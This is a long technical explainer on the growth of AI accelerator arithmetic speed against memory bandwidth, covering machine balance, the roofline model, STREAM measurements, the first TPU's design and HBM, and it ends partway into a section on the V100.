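# How fast accelerator arithmetic and memory bandwidth have grown

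## Arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth and the ratio between them

An AI accelerator is a chip that does the matrix arithmetic used in machine learning. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were originally designed to draw images on screens, or tensor processing units (TPUs), which Google designs for neural networks. An accelerator's performance depends largely on its arithmetic speed, measured in operations per second, and its memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second that can move between the chip and its main memory. Both have grown exponentially for decades, but arithmetic speed has grown faster. This has led to a problem engineers call the memory wall. Beyond some point, faster arithmetic does not help a chip finish its work sooner, because data does not arrive from memory fast enough.

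How much faster arithmetic has grown than memory bandwidth depends on which chips and number formats one counts. *AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is the source of the most quoted figures. It found that, over about 20 years of server hardware, peak arithmetic speed grew threefold every two years while memory bandwidth grew 1.6-fold. In 2023, the research group Epoch AI found slower growth and a much smaller gap among 47 accelerators common in machine-learning experiments. Arithmetic speed, compared in a single 32-bit number format, doubled every 2.3 years and bandwidth about every 4.1 years, or roughly 1.8-fold and 1.4-fold growth every two years.

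### What happens to a byte from memory

A trained neural network consists mostly of large matrices of numbers, called weights, and running it mostly means multiplying those matrices by other numbers. The weights are stored in the accelerator's main memory. According to NVIDIA's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide*, data move from main memory through a cache (a small, fast store on the chip itself) to one of many processing units, which multiply pairs of numbers and add the products to running totals. Results return to memory by the same route. NVIDIA's A100 GPU has 108 of these units, a 40 MB cache and 80 GB of main memory, so the cache can hold about one two-thousandth as much as main memory.

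Most of the trouble follows from that ratio. Once a number is on the chip, the circuits can reuse it many times with little extra time or energy, but the weights of a large model do not fit there, so the chip has to fetch them again for the next round of work. NVIDIA (2022) presented the 50 MB cache on the H100, the A100's successor, as a way to reduce trips to main memory. These trips use energy as well as time. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, puts the energy of one main-memory access at roughly a hundred times that of an on-chip access.

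Main memory uses a technology called DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), while caches use SRAM, which SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall* describes as extremely fast but low in density. DRAM comes in several kinds:

- DDR is the ordinary kind in servers and personal computers. It is cheap and dense, and its bandwidth is low.
- GDDR is a variant for graphics cards, with faster connections to the processor.
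- HBM (high-bandwidth memory) consists of DRAM dies in a vertical stack, which sits beside the processor in the same package and connects to it over very wide data paths. It costs much more to make than DDR, and all the leading accelerators for generative AI use it.

The main data-centre version of the H100 has five HBM stacks holding 80 GB, and NVIDIA rates their combined bandwidth at 3.35 terabytes (trillion bytes) per second. At that rate the chip needs about 24 milliseconds to read its whole memory once. This limits how fast a chatbot can respond. A language model ordinarily writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and a model that uses all its weights for every token has to read all of them each time. If the weights take up 70 GB on a single H100, one user with the chip to themselves gets at most about 48 tokens a second this way. Faster arithmetic would not raise that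 limit.

### Peak FLOP/s and number formats

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, which is an addition or multiplication of numbers stored in a computer's version of scientific notation. Peak FLOP/s is the maker's rating for how many of these a chip can do per second, calculated from the chip's design rather than measured in a test. It equals the number of processing units, times the multiply-adds each unit completes per clock tick, times the clock rate, times two, because a multiply-add counts as two operations. NVIDIA's guide lists the A100 at 1.41 GHz and 312 TFLOP/s (trillion FLOP/s) in a 16-bit format. With 108 units, this works out to 1,024 multiply-adds per unit per tick.

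Real programs fall short of the rating. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's 2025 online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, says that H100s usually reach about 80–85% of it.

The rating also means little without the number format, which is how the computer stores each number, especially how many bits it uses. FP32 uses 32 bits, or four bytes. One bit holds the sign, some hold the exponent, which sets the range of sizes the format can cover, and the rest hold the digits, which set the precision. FP16 and BF16 both use 16 bits, but BF16 gives more of them to the exponent. FP8 and FP4 use eight and four bits, and INT8 stores whole numbers in eight. One of the two FP8 variants on the H100 has one sign bit, four exponent bits and three bits for the digits. Neural networks tolerate this low precision surprisingly well, and using fewer bits per number lets a designer fit more operations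 per second into the same area of chip.

So one chip has many peak rates. The H100's general-purpose circuits reach 67 TFLOP/s in FP32. Its matrix units, which only multiply small blocks of matrices and which NVIDIA calls tensor cores, reach about 989 TFLOP/s in FP16 or BF16. NVIDIA's February 2023 H100 datasheet lists 1,979 TFLOP/s for the matrix units, with a footnote explaining that this rate assumes sparsity and is halved without it. The sparse rate applies only when a fixed share of the matrix entries are zeros that the chip can skip. The dense rate of 989 TFLOP/s applies to ordinary matrices.

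### Machine balance

Dividing peak FLOP/s by memory bandwidth gives the machine balance, in FLOP per byte. For the H100 in 16-bit arithmetic:

989 trillion FLOP/s ÷ 3.35 trillion bytes/s ≈ 295 FLOP per byte

The chip can perform 295 operations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory, or almost 600 for each 16-bit number, which takes up two bytes. A rising machine balance means that bandwidth is falling relative to arithmetic speed. Some authors prefer the inverse, bytes per FLOP, which is about 0.0034 here and falls as arithmetic outgrows bandwidth.

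The balance depends on which arithmetic rating is used. With the sparse rating, the same chip has a balance of 591 FLOP per byte, and with the FP32 rating, 20. The name "H100" is also ambiguous, because NVIDIA sells several versions. The PCIe card in the 2023 datasheet has slower arithmetic, but its memory, at 2 TB/s, is slower by a larger factor, which gives it a balance of about 378 in dense 16-bit arithmetic. The later H100 NVL, with 3.9 TB/s, has a balance of about 214. The slope of a growth curve therefore depends on which of these figures it includes.

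Sources also measure the ratio in different units. University of Texas at Austin's *SC16 Invited Talk* (2016), a source for the ratio's older history, counts operations per 64-bit word of memory traffic, which gives numbers eight times as large as a count per byte. NVIDIA's guides call the quantity the "ops:byte ratio".

### The roofline rule

Whether a high machine balance limits a program's speed depends on the program's arithmetic intensity, the number of operations it performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. An H100 can do 295 operations in the time it takes to move one byte, so a program with an intensity of 10 will leave the chip's arithmetic circuits idle most of the time.

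Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2008), in *Roofline*, turned this into a rule that programmers still use:

reachable FLOP/s = min(peak FLOP/s, memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

The time a program needs for arithmetic is its number of operations divided by peak FLOP/s, and the time it needs for memory traffic is the number of bytes moved divided by bandwidth. If the chip can do both at once, the program takes as long as the longer of the two. Arithmetic takes longer exactly when the program's intensity exceeds the machine balance, and such a program is compute-bound. Below the machine balance, it is bandwidth-bound. A graph of reachable speed against intensity is shaped like a roof, rising until intensity reaches the machine balance and staying flat beyond it.

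Williams and colleagues showed the effect of moving the corner by comparing two AMD processors. The Opteron X4 fitted the same socket as the older X2, so it had the same memory channels, but its peak arithmetic speed was slightly more than four times as high. This moved the corner from about 1 FLOP per byte to 4.4. By this rule, a program with an intensity below 1 gained nothing from the new chip, and only programs above 4.4 could gain the full factor of four.

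They used the term "operational intensity" because "arithmetic intensity" at the time referred to traffic between the processor and its cache, and they wanted to count only the traffic that gets past the caches to DRAM. Later authors mostly returned to the older name but kept the new definition. ATPESC's *Tools Roofline* (2026), the slides of a supercomputing course at Argonne National Laboratory, warns that this DRAM traffic can differ a lot from the bytes a program requests.

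The rule gives an optimistic upper bound. If a chip cannot overlap arithmetic with memory traffic at all, the two times add up, which at worst doubles the total. Small jobs can fall far below both lines. NVIDIA's guide gives the example of a single thread that reads 16 bytes and does 16,000 operations on them. Its intensity is 1,000 operations per byte, but it leaves nearly the whole GPU idle because one thread cannot keep thousands of circuits busy.

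### Matrix times vector, matrix times matrix

Neural networks spend most of their time on two kinds of multiplication, and these sit at opposite ends of the roofline. To multiply a matrix of M rows and K columns by one of K rows and N columns takes 2MNK operations. If each number occupies two bytes and crosses the memory link once, the traffic is 2(MK + KN + MN) bytes. The arithmetic intensity is therefore

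MNK ÷ (MK + KN + MN)

NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide* calculates the intensity for a square matrix with 8,192 rows. Multiplying it by another of the same size gives an intensity of 2,730, because each number takes part in thousands of operations once it is on the chip. An H100 can run that multiplication at its full rated speed. When a single vector replaces the second matrix (N = 1), the chip uses each weight for only one multiply-add. The intensity drops to just below 1, which limits an H100 to about 3.35 TFLOP/s, a third of one percent of its peak.

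NVIDIA's intermediate case has N = 128 and an intensity of 124. On the V100, a GPU with 125 TFLOP/s and about 900 GB/s of memory bandwidth, this multiplication is only just bandwidth-bound and can reach 89% of peak arithmetic speed. On an H100, it can reach 42%. It runs up to 3.7 times as fast as on the V100, in line with the growth in bandwidth, but peak arithmetic speed rose almost eightfold.

A language model processes many tokens of a prompt together, multiplying matrices by matrices, but when it writes an answer for one user it handles one token at a time, multiplying matrices by vectors. Gholami and colleagues measured the difference on an Intel server processor using two older models of similar size, BERT-Base, which processes all its tokens at once, and GPT-2, which generates them one by one. GPT-2 took significantly longer at every text length they tried, although the two models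 needed roughly the same number of operations.

The usual remedy is batching, where the operator runs many users' requests together so that each weight is fetched once for all of them. As long as the batch is small compared with the dimensions of the matrix, the arithmetic intensity in 16-bit formats roughly equals the number of tokens in the batch. How To Scale Your Model puts the crossover from memory-bound to compute-bound at about 240 tokens for a Google TPU v5e and just under 300 for an H100. Narrower number formats raise the machine balance but also use fewer bytes per number, so they don't necessarily change the crossover.

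### Converting between growth rates

Writers express growth in four ways: as a multiple every two years, a percentage per year, a doubling time, or orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year. All four describe the same exponential curve, and the easiest way to convert between them is to use the yearly growth factor, *a*.

- From a multiple per two years, *a* is its square root. For 3.0 that is 1.73.
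- Percent a year is 100 × (*a* − 1), here 73%.
- The doubling time is ln 2 ÷ ln *a*, here 1.26 years.
- Orders of magnitude a year are log₁₀ *a*, here 0.24.

Tripling in two years is slower than growth of 100% a year, which would be a fourfold rise over the same period. A common mistake is to halve the 200% two-year increase to get 100% a year.

The table gives three pairs of estimates in all four units. The middle pair comes from *Memory Bandwidth and System Balance in HPC Systems* (2021), a talk about processors for scientific computing that gives its rates in percent per year.

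| Series | Multiple per two years | Percent a year | Doubling time (years) | Orders of magnitude a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gholami and colleagues: peak arithmetic | 3.0 | 73 | 1.26 | 0.24 |
| The same: DRAM bandwidth | 1.6 | 26 | 2.9 | 0.10 |
| *Memory Bandwidth and System Balance in HPC Systems*: peak arithmetic per socket | 2.3–2.6 | 50–60 | 1.5–1.7 | 0.18–0.20 |
| The same: memory bandwidth | 1.5 | 23 | 3.3 | 0.09 |
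| Epoch AI: peak 32-bit arithmetic | 1.8 | 35 | 2.3 | 0.13 |
| The same: memory bandwidth | 1.4 | 18 | 4.1 | 0.07 |

The growth of machine balance can be calculated from each pair of growth rates. With multiples, one divides, so 3.0 ÷ 1.6 gives growth of 1.9 times per two years. With orders of magnitude, one subtracts, which makes them the most convenient unit for this purpose. With doubling times, one has to subtract the inverses. On the figures of Gholami and colleagues, machine balance doubles about every 2.2 years. The 2021 talk implies a doubling every 2.6 to 3.5 years, and Epoch AI's rates imply one about every 5.2 years.

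## 1990 to 2015: the ratio measured on processors and early GPUs

The gap between arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth is older than AI accelerators. In *Why Aren't Operating Systems Getting Faster As Fast as Hardware?* (1990), John Ousterhout compared ten computers. One test copied large blocks of data from one part of memory to another, and Ousterhout divided the copying speed by the processor's MIPS rating, a rough measure of its speed on integer instructions. The MicroVAX II, the slowest machine, copied 3.3 MB a second and had a rating of 0.9, or 3.7 MB a second per MIPS. The DECstation 5000 had 20 times the rating but copied less than four times as fast, so its figure was 0.7.

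Much of the drop came from a change in processor design. Most of the newer machines were RISC designs, whose simpler instructions made processors much faster but did not speed up memory. Ousterhout treated this three- to fourfold loss as a one-time effect. He still expected memory to improve more slowly than processors in the following years, partly because workstation makers had to keep costs down and might skimp on memory systems.

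### The STREAM benchmark

Most of the measurements that involved floating-point arithmetic, which Ousterhout's test did not, came from John McCalpin. He wrote a small program called STREAM in 1991 while at the University of Delaware's College of Marine Studies. According to his slides for *Memory Bandwidth and System Balance in HPC Systems*, he wanted a very simple stand-in for ocean circulation models, which run through long arrays of numbers and do little arithmetic on each one.

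STREAM times four loops over arrays of 64-bit numbers, which take up eight bytes each. The benchmark's home page at the University of Virginia gives the bytes and operations for one step of each loop:

| Loop | Calculation | Bytes | Floating-point operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | a = b | 16 | 0 |
| Scale | a = q × b | 16 | 1 |
| Add | a = b + c | 24 | 1 |
| Triad | a = b + q × c | 24 | 2 |

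Triad reads two numbers, multiplies one of them by a constant, adds the other and writes the result. It performs two operations for every 24 bytes moved, an arithmetic intensity of one-twelfth of a FLOP per byte. At that intensity, memory bandwidth limits the running time on almost any processor.

The rules require each array to be at least four times as large as all the last-level caches combined, so that caches don't inflate the measured bandwidth. A run on 16 processors with 8 MB of cache each therefore needs about 1.5 GB for its three arrays. The program repeats each loop, typically ten times, and reports the fastest run. Each loop also uses the output of an earlier one, because some compilers deleted whole loops from the first versions when nothing used their results.

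STREAM counts only the bytes that the program explicitly reads or writes. Many processors also read a block of memory into the cache before overwriting it. McCalpin explained in his notes for the University of Texas at Austin that this makes the real traffic 3/2 of the counted traffic in Copy and Scale, and 4/3 in Add and Triad. Such a processor can therefore score at most two-thirds of its rated bandwidth in Copy and Scale, and three-quarters in Add and Triad. Some processors have special store instructions that avoid the extra read.

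### Sustained bandwidth and machine balance

McCalpin measured bandwidth himself because, as he complained in *A Survey of Memory Bandwidth and Machine Balance* (1995), few manufacturers published even a peak figure, and ordinary programs often got only a small fraction of that peak.

The main cause was latency, the delay between requesting data and receiving it. To use all of its memory bandwidth, a processor has to send new requests before earlier ones are filled, and the amount of data in transit must equal latency times bandwidth. In an example from McCalpin's slides, a 2005 AMD Opteron with a latency of 60 nanoseconds and a bandwidth of 6.4 GB/s needs 384 bytes in transit, or six 64-byte blocks. In the 1995 survey, only the machines with IBM's Power2 processor could have more than one such request outstanding, and they were limited to two.

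Earlier authors had defined machine balance using peak rates for both arithmetic and memory. McCalpin replaced the second with his measured rate:

balance = peak floating-point operations per cycle ÷ sustained memory operations per cycle

A memory operation here moves one 64-bit word. This balance is higher than the one calculated from the same machine's rated figures, because it divides the maker's peak arithmetic rate by measured bandwidth, which is always lower than rated bandwidth.

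The survey found that the ratio of arithmetic speed to memory bandwidth differed sharply between types of computer. Vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to a long row of numbers, had very expensive memory systems that could do about one load or store per floating-point operation. One processor of a Cray Y-MP could move 500 million words (4 GB) a second, according to Netlib, a repository of mathematical software. Machines in which several cached processors shared one memory typically sustained only 5–10% of the bandwidth needed to keep their arithmetic units busy. When McCalpin ran an ocean model on a range of machines, its speed closely followed their sustained bandwidth and had little to do with their scores on SPECfp92, the standard floating-point benchmark of the time.

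### Growth rates from 1995 and 2016

McCalpin's 1995 survey relied on other people's estimates that the fastest microprocessors were improving by about 80% a year and memory devices by about 7%. It also cited an early version of Wulf and McKee's 1995 paper on the "memory wall", which introduced that phrase.

McCalpin (1996) concluded in a companion paper, *Recent Historical Trends*, that machine balance should be rising by 73% a year. That figure comes from subtracting 7% from 80%, but the correct calculation is to divide 1.80 by 1.07, which gives 68%. DEC and SGI computers and the IBM PC line followed the 73% curve closely from 1990 to 1995, but IBM's RS/6000 workstations did not. IBM had widened the path to memory and added a second unit for loads and stores, which kept the balance constant at a significantly higher price. A maker could therefore add bandwidth even when memory devices were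 hardly getting faster.

By 2016 McCalpin had 25 years of data. In a talk at that year's supercomputing conference, he gave the rates he repeated in 2021, 50–60% a year for arithmetic and 23% for bandwidth, which imply that the ratio grew 22–30% a year. But his slides also plot the ratio for actual computers, and the fitted line rises only 14.2% a year, doubling every 5.2 years. Over 24 years, the ratio grows 24-fold according to the fitted line, but at least 117-fold according to the separate rates.

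The choice of computers probably explains some of this. The line is fitted to 11 systems sold between about 1990 and 2014, and McCalpin writes in his notes for the University of Texas at Austin that he chose commercially successful machines with very good memory for their time. The first two are IBM RS/6000s, from the only product line whose balance had not worsened in the early 1990s.

The 50–60% rate may also be too high for ordinary server chips. McCalpin split the peak speed of median-priced Intel server processors into its factors. In 2003, such a chip had one core doing two 64-bit operations per cycle at 2.8 GHz. By 2015, it had 12 cores, each doing 16 operations per cycle at 2.1 GHz, the clock speed it could sustain during heavy arithmetic. Peak speed therefore rose 72-fold, or 43% a year. Bandwidth grew 23% a year, so the ratio rose 16% a year, close to the fitted line.

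After 2003, makers sped up processors entirely by adding cores and making each core handle more numbers at a time, not by raising clock speeds. Memory had no cheap equivalent to either change. A DRAM cell's cycle time had barely changed in 20 years. Several memory modules usually shared one set of wires, which made high signal rates difficult, and widening the connection meant paying for more pins on the processor. Memory designers had also prioritized capacity over bandwidth.

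The change affected real programs, such as the weather model WRF. In an interview with Trader (2016), *STREAM Benchmark Author McCalpin Traces System Balance Trends*, McCalpin said that WRF spent about 30% of its time on memory access and 70% on computing on dual-core Opterons in 2006, and that these proportions were reversed on Intel's processors of about 2015.

### Dongarra's account, from the Cray-1 onward

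Jack Dongarra, who helped create the Linpack benchmark used to rank the fastest supercomputers, described a similar trend in his Turing Award lecture, which The Next Platform's *Compute Is Easy, Memory Is Harder And Harder* (2022) quoted at length. The Cray-1 could do two floating-point operations and three data movements at the same time, and processors of that period generally managed about one operation per data movement. The ratio rose to ten over the next 20 years and later reached 100, or about 200 on some machines.

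These are round numbers, and Dongarra did not say in the quoted passage how large a data movement is. If it is a 64-bit word, 200 operations per movement is 25 FLOP per byte. The processor in China's Sunway TaihuLight, the fastest supercomputer of 2016, had a similar ratio. Dongarra (2016), in *An Overview of High Performance Computing and Benchmark Changes for the Future*, listed the processor at about 3 TFLOP/s and 136.5 GB/s, which is 22 FLOP per byte, or 176 per word.

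TaihuLight reached 74% of its peak on Linpack, which consists mostly of multiplying dense matrices. On HPCG, a benchmark that Dongarra helped design to resemble ordinary scientific programs, it reached 0.3%. On a single chip, a 68-core Intel Xeon Phi with a 64-bit peak of 2,662 GFLOP/s, Dongarra measured 2,100 GFLOP/s for multiplying matrices and about 80 GFLOP/s for multiplying a matrix by a vector.

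### GPUs before matrix units

GPUs complicate the history because their makers designed them for graphics, where 32-bit numbers are enough, while supercomputing centres compared machines in 64-bit arithmetic. Each core in Intel's server processors can do exactly twice as many 32-bit operations per cycle as 64-bit ones, but the gap could be much larger on graphics and games hardware. The processor in Sony's PlayStation had a peak of 205 GFLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic and 15 in 64-bit, according to Dongarra (2025), in *High-Performance Computing and Responsibly Reckless Algorithms*. Its memory bandwidth was the same in both cases, so its machine balance in FLOP per byte was almost 14 times as high in 32-bit arithmetic.

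Early GPUs looked well balanced in McCalpin's comparisons because, as he noted for the University of Texas at Austin, they did few 64-bit operations per second relative to their memory bandwidth. They lost this advantage when makers raised the 64-bit rate.

For 2012, McCalpin compared three products: NVIDIA's K20X, a GPU card for computing; Intel's first Xeon Phi, a card with 60 simple processor cores; and an ordinary eight-core Xeon. Their ratios of arithmetic to memory bandwidth were fairly similar. In his chart, all three were below 100 operations per 64-bit word, or more than 0.08 bytes of sustained bandwidth per FLOP. The traditional goal in supercomputer design had been one byte per FLOP.

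The two cards had a ratio of memory bandwidth to arithmetic similar to the Xeon's only because they used GDDR5 instead of DDR. The Xeon Phi's 60 cores each did 16 operations per cycle at 1.05 GHz, for a peak of 1,008 GFLOP/s. The Xeon's peak was 192 GFLOP/s, so the Xeon Phi needed roughly five times the Xeon's bandwidth to have a similar ratio.

Limited memory bandwidth also slows a GPU more than a processor with the same balance, because the GPU's caches are much smaller and it accesses main memory more often. Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory with more than 18,000 NVIDIA GPUs, reached 65% of its peak on Linpack and 1.2% on HPCG in Dongarra's 2016 tables. Japan's K computer, which had no GPUs, reached 5.3% on HPCG.

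### Why the measured rates differ

The divergence was thus well under way before anyone put matrix units in a GPU, but estimates of its speed covered a wide range.

| Estimate | Growth of the ratio per year | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| McCalpin: processor and memory-device trends cited in 1995 | 68% | 1.3 |
| McCalpin: arithmetic and bandwidth rates given in 2016 | 22–30% | 2.6–3.5 |
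| McCalpin: line fitted to systems of 1990–2014 | 14% | 5.2 |
| Dongarra, quoted by The Next Platform: from 1 to 10 in 20 years | 12% | 6.0 |

The two slowest rates agree quite well, although they come from different people and partly different periods. The 68% figure is the least useful for bandwidth, because it is based on the speed of memory devices and leaves out the bandwidth that makers gained from wider connections.

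Using sustained instead of rated bandwidth affects the older data most. In the early 1990s, programs could often reach only a small share of rated bandwidth, so a better cache design could raise sustained bandwidth without any change to the memory chips. The share later stabilized. In a 2023 post on the University of Texas at Austin's *STREAM benchmark* page, McCalpin put it at 75–85% for most high-end processors over the preceding 15 to 20 years. At those shares, using rated bandwidth makes the balance look 15–25% lower but hardly changes its growth rate.

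Other choices can affect machine balance far more. The University of Virginia database includes a four-core Intel chip whose balance counts the arithmetic of only one core, because the tester got slightly better bandwidth using one core. Using all four would raise the balance slightly more than fourfold, as much as ten years of growth on McCalpin's fitted line. Switching the PlayStation chip from 64-bit to 32-bit arithmetic raises its balance by as much as almost 20 years of growth. A series that changes number format partway through can therefore show a steep rise in machine balance even if the balance in each format has barely changed.

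## 2015 to 2021: matrix units, 16-bit arithmetic and stacked memory

The first TPU, which Google began using to run neural networks in 2015, had 33 times the peak arithmetic speed of the GPU dies in Google's data centres but only about a fifth of their memory bandwidth. Part of its speed advantage came from using 8-bit integers instead of 32-bit floating point. NVIDIA added matrix units to its GPUs in 2017, and both companies moved to HBM at about the same time. These changes raised arithmetic speed and bandwidth in large steps, some of which could not be repeated.

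### How a matrix unit works

To do one multiply-add, an ordinary processor core decodes an instruction, reads the numbers from registers (small memories next to the arithmetic circuits), does the calculation and writes back the result. The calculation uses little of the energy. *Architectures for the AI Era* (Jouppi, 2025) gives 0.03 picojoules for an 8-bit addition on a 45-nanometre chip. The chip researcher Mark Horowitz estimates that a register access takes about 6 picojoules and handling the instruction takes 20 to 40. A matrix unit avoids most of this overhead by doing many multiply-adds for each number it reads and each instruction it receives.

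Matrix multiplication lets a chip do more arithmetic for each number it reads, because each number in an *n* × *n* matrix takes part in *n* multiply-adds. NVIDIA's V100, the company's first GPU with matrix units, has 640 of them, and each multiplies 4 × 4 matrices. According to NVIDIA (2017), one unit does 64 multiply-adds per clock cycle. The two input matrices hold 32 numbers in total, whereas 64 separate multiply-adds would have to read 128.

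Google's first TPU has a single, much larger unit, a grid of 256 × 256 multipliers. Jouppi, Young and colleagues (2017), in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*, describe how it works:

1. The chip loads a 256 × 256 block of weights into the grid, one for each multiplier, and the weights stay there.
2. On every clock tick, 256 input values enter at the left edge. They then move across the grid from one multiplier to the next.
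3. Each multiplier multiplies the passing value by its own weight and adds the product to a running total, which moves down the grid.
4. The finished totals leave at the bottom and collect in a store below the grid.

Engineers call this a systolic array. When full, it does 65,536 multiply-adds per clock cycle but takes in only 256 new values. According to Google's tutorial at Hot Chips (2019), a chip-design conference, the array uses each operand 128 or 256 times, depending on the array's size. Jouppi says this cuts the energy overhead per operation more than tenfold.

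Matrix units also do more arithmetic per instruction. One 12-byte instruction on the first TPU can multiply a batch of inputs by the stored weights, which takes 13 million multiply-adds for a batch of 200. On the P100, the V100's predecessor, each core did only two operations per 16-bit arithmetic instruction. The TPU's control circuitry takes up only 2% of the die.

Narrow number formats also save area. The size of a floating-point multiplier grows roughly with the square of the number of digits of precision it handles. Counting the leading digit that the formats leave implicit, FP32 has 24 binary digits of precision, FP16 has 11 and BF16 has 8. An FP16 multiplier needs about a fifth of the area of an FP32 multiplier, and a BF16 multiplier about a ninth. Jouppi and colleagues cite an estimate that multiplying eight-bit integers can take a sixth of the energy and area of multiplying 16-bit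 floating-point numbers. Designers reduce precision less for additions, because long sums lose accuracy if each step rounds the result. The V100 can add the products of 16-bit numbers in FP32, and Google's second TPU always does so.

A larger grid uses each number more times, because its arithmetic grows with its area while its input grows only with its edges. But many neural networks have matrices that leave part of a large grid empty. Google's slides for Hot Chips (2020) compare one 256 × 256 grid, four of 128 × 128 and sixteen of 64 × 64, which all have the same peak speed. Going from 256 to 128 halved the number of operations per operand but raised the share of multipliers doing useful work 1.6-fold. Going to 64 halved the operations per operand again and barely raised that share, so Google chose 128 for its second TPU.

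All this reuse happens after the weights have reached the chip, so it does not help a bandwidth-bound program.

### TPU v1: fast arithmetic, slow memory

Google started the TPU project in 2013, after projecting that it would have to double its data centres if people used voice search for three minutes a day. Its engineers designed, built and deployed the chip in 15 months. They gave it 8 GiB of DDR3 memory to hold the weights.

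The grid runs at 700 MHz, so its peak is 65,536 × 2 × 700 million, or 92 trillion operations a second (TOPS). The memory delivers 34 GB/s, which gives a machine balance of about 2,700 operations per byte. Jouppi and colleagues give it as 1,350 because they count a multiply-add as one operation. If a multiply-add counts as two, an Intel server processor of the time had a balance of about 26, and a die of NVIDIA's K80 GPU had about 18.

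The engineers gave the chip room for 4,096 rows of running totals. They calculated that each weight had to serve about 1,350 inputs for the grid to run at full speed, rounded this up to 2,048, and then doubled it so that the chip could collect one set of totals while emptying another.

In practice, few programs came close. Jouppi and colleagues tested six applications that represented 95% of the work Google's TPUs were doing in July 2016. Two were plain networks of fully connected layers (MLPs), two were recurrent networks of a kind then common in translation (LSTMs), and two were convolutional networks (CNNs), which mostly process images. The limits in this table follow from the roofline rule:

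| Application | Multiply-adds per byte of weights | Roofline limit (TOPS) | Measured speed (TOPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP0 | 200 | 13.6 | 12.3 |
| MLP1 | 168 | 11.4 | 9.7 |
| LSTM0 | 64 | 4.4 | 3.7 |
| LSTM1 | 96 | 6.5 | 2.8 |
| CNN0 | 2,888 | 92 | 86.0 |
| CNN1 | 1,750 | 92 | 14.1 |

The chip's memory limited the MLPs and LSTMs, which made up 90% of TPU use, to 5–15% of its peak speed. Three of these four networks came fairly close to their limits. LSTM1 did worse, probably in part because each of its 600 × 600 matrices needed nine blocks but filled only 61% of their area. CNN1 should have run at full speed, but some of its layers were too small to fill the grid. It also spent about 35% of its time waiting for the weights of four layers that used each weight only 32 times.

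Larger batches would have helped, but most of these programs served users who were waiting for an answer. MLP0's developers required 99% of responses within 7 milliseconds, which limited its batch to about 200. In 2014, some people at Google had expected batches big enough to reach peak speed.

Jouppi and colleagues then used a performance model, whose results differed from the real chip's by 8% on average, to calculate how other designs would have performed. Quadrupling the memory bandwidth would have made the applications three times as fast on average. Quadrupling the clock rate would have done almost nothing for the MLPs and LSTMs but would have about doubled the speed of the CNNs. A 512 × 512 grid would have made the chip slightly slower. For example, it would have covered a 600 × 600 matrix in four steps instead of nine, but each step would have taken four times as long, raising the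 total time from 18 to 32 microseconds.

The TPU's designers also worked out a redesign that used GDDR5, the memory on the K80. It would have raised bandwidth more than fivefold and lowered the balance from 1,350 to 250 multiply-adds per byte. On an average weighted by Google's use of each application, the chip would have been 3.9 times as fast, or 3.2 times after allowing for the time it spent exchanging data with the host processor. The extra memory channels would have made the die about 10% bigger, and a server with four TPUs would have drawn about 900 watts instead of 861. By the designers' calculation, the faster memory would have been well worth the extra area and power, but they did not have time to design the interface.

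Even with DDR3 memory, a TPU was 15 times as fast as a K80 die on Google's mix of work, but on LSTM1 it was no faster than the K80, which had almost five times the bandwidth. Jouppi and colleagues concluded that a huge, cheap resource can be cost-effective even when little of it is used. A high machine balance can therefore be a reasonable design choice if multipliers are cheap, even when most programs leave many of them idle.

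### How HBM delivers bandwidth

The bandwidth of a memory interface is the number of data wires times the rate at which each one carries bits. In HBM, every stack has an interface 1,024 bits wide, so

bandwidth in GB/s = stacks × 1,024 × rate per pin in Gbit/s ÷ 8

HBM gets its bandwidth from a wide interface. NVIDIA's M40, a GPU with GDDR5, had a 384-bit interface and a bandwidth of 288 GB/s, or 6 Gbit/s for each data wire. The P100 of 2016, which replaced GDDR5 with HBM2, a version of HBM, had 4,096 data wires running at only 1.4 Gbit/s each. Its interface was almost 11 times as wide and ran at less than a quarter of the rate per wire, which gave it 2.5 times the bandwidth.

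A wide interface is difficult to build when the memory chips sit around the processor on a circuit board, so the P100's designers put stacks of memory inside the processor's package. NVIDIA describes each stack as four memory dies on top of a base die, with more than 5,000 vertical connections running through each memory die. The wires between the stacks and the GPU run through an interposer, a flat piece of silicon beneath both. *Pascal GPU with NVLink*, a conference talk by the NVIDIA engineers Danskin and Foley (2016), lists "very short wires" as a feature of designing for HBM.

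For the P100, the formula gives 4 × 1,024 × 1.406 ÷ 8 = 720 GB/s. The pin rate is twice the memory clock of 703 MHz, because the memory transfers data twice per tick. NVIDIA (2020) lists the clocks and widths for the P100, V100 and the 40 GB version of the A100. For the 80 GB version, the table derives the rate from the rated bandwidth:

| Accelerator | Stacks | Rate per pin (Gbit/s) | Bandwidth per stack (GB/s) | Total bandwidth (GB/s) |
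|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 4 | 1.41 | 180 | 720 |
| V100 | 4 | 1.76 | 225 | 900 |
| A100 40 GB | 5 | 2.43 | 311 | 1,555 |
| A100 80 GB | 5 | 3.19 | 408 | 2,039 |

The V100's 25% gain in memory bandwidth over the P100 came entirely from faster pins. The first A100 had 73% more bandwidth than the V100 because a fifth stack made the memory interface 25% wider and the pins were 38% faster. The die has connections for a sixth stack, but NVIDIA left that stack out of the product. The 80 GB A100 kept the same width and gained another 31% from HBM2e, a faster generation of the memory.

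These ratings leave out some improvements. Error correction reduced the bandwidth of GDDR5 by 12–15% on typical workloads, but did not reduce that of HBM2. This may be why NVIDIA's *Inside Pascal* (2016) says the P100 has three times the M40's bandwidth, although its table implies only 2.5 times. The article also gives the P100's bandwidth as both 720 and 732 GB/s. NVIDIA's datasheet uses the higher number, but only 720 matches the clock speed the company published later. In NVIDIA's tests, the V100 delivered 1.5 times the P100's bandwidth, twice the improvement its rating suggests. The extra gain came from a new memory controller that let programs use up to 95% of the rated bandwidth.

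### The V100's jump and the growth after it

NVIDIA advertised the V100 as having up to 12 times the P100's peak speed for training. *NVIDIA Volta Architecture* (Larkin, 2018) lists this ratio alongside those for ordinary arithmetic (1.5) and memory bandwidth (1.2).

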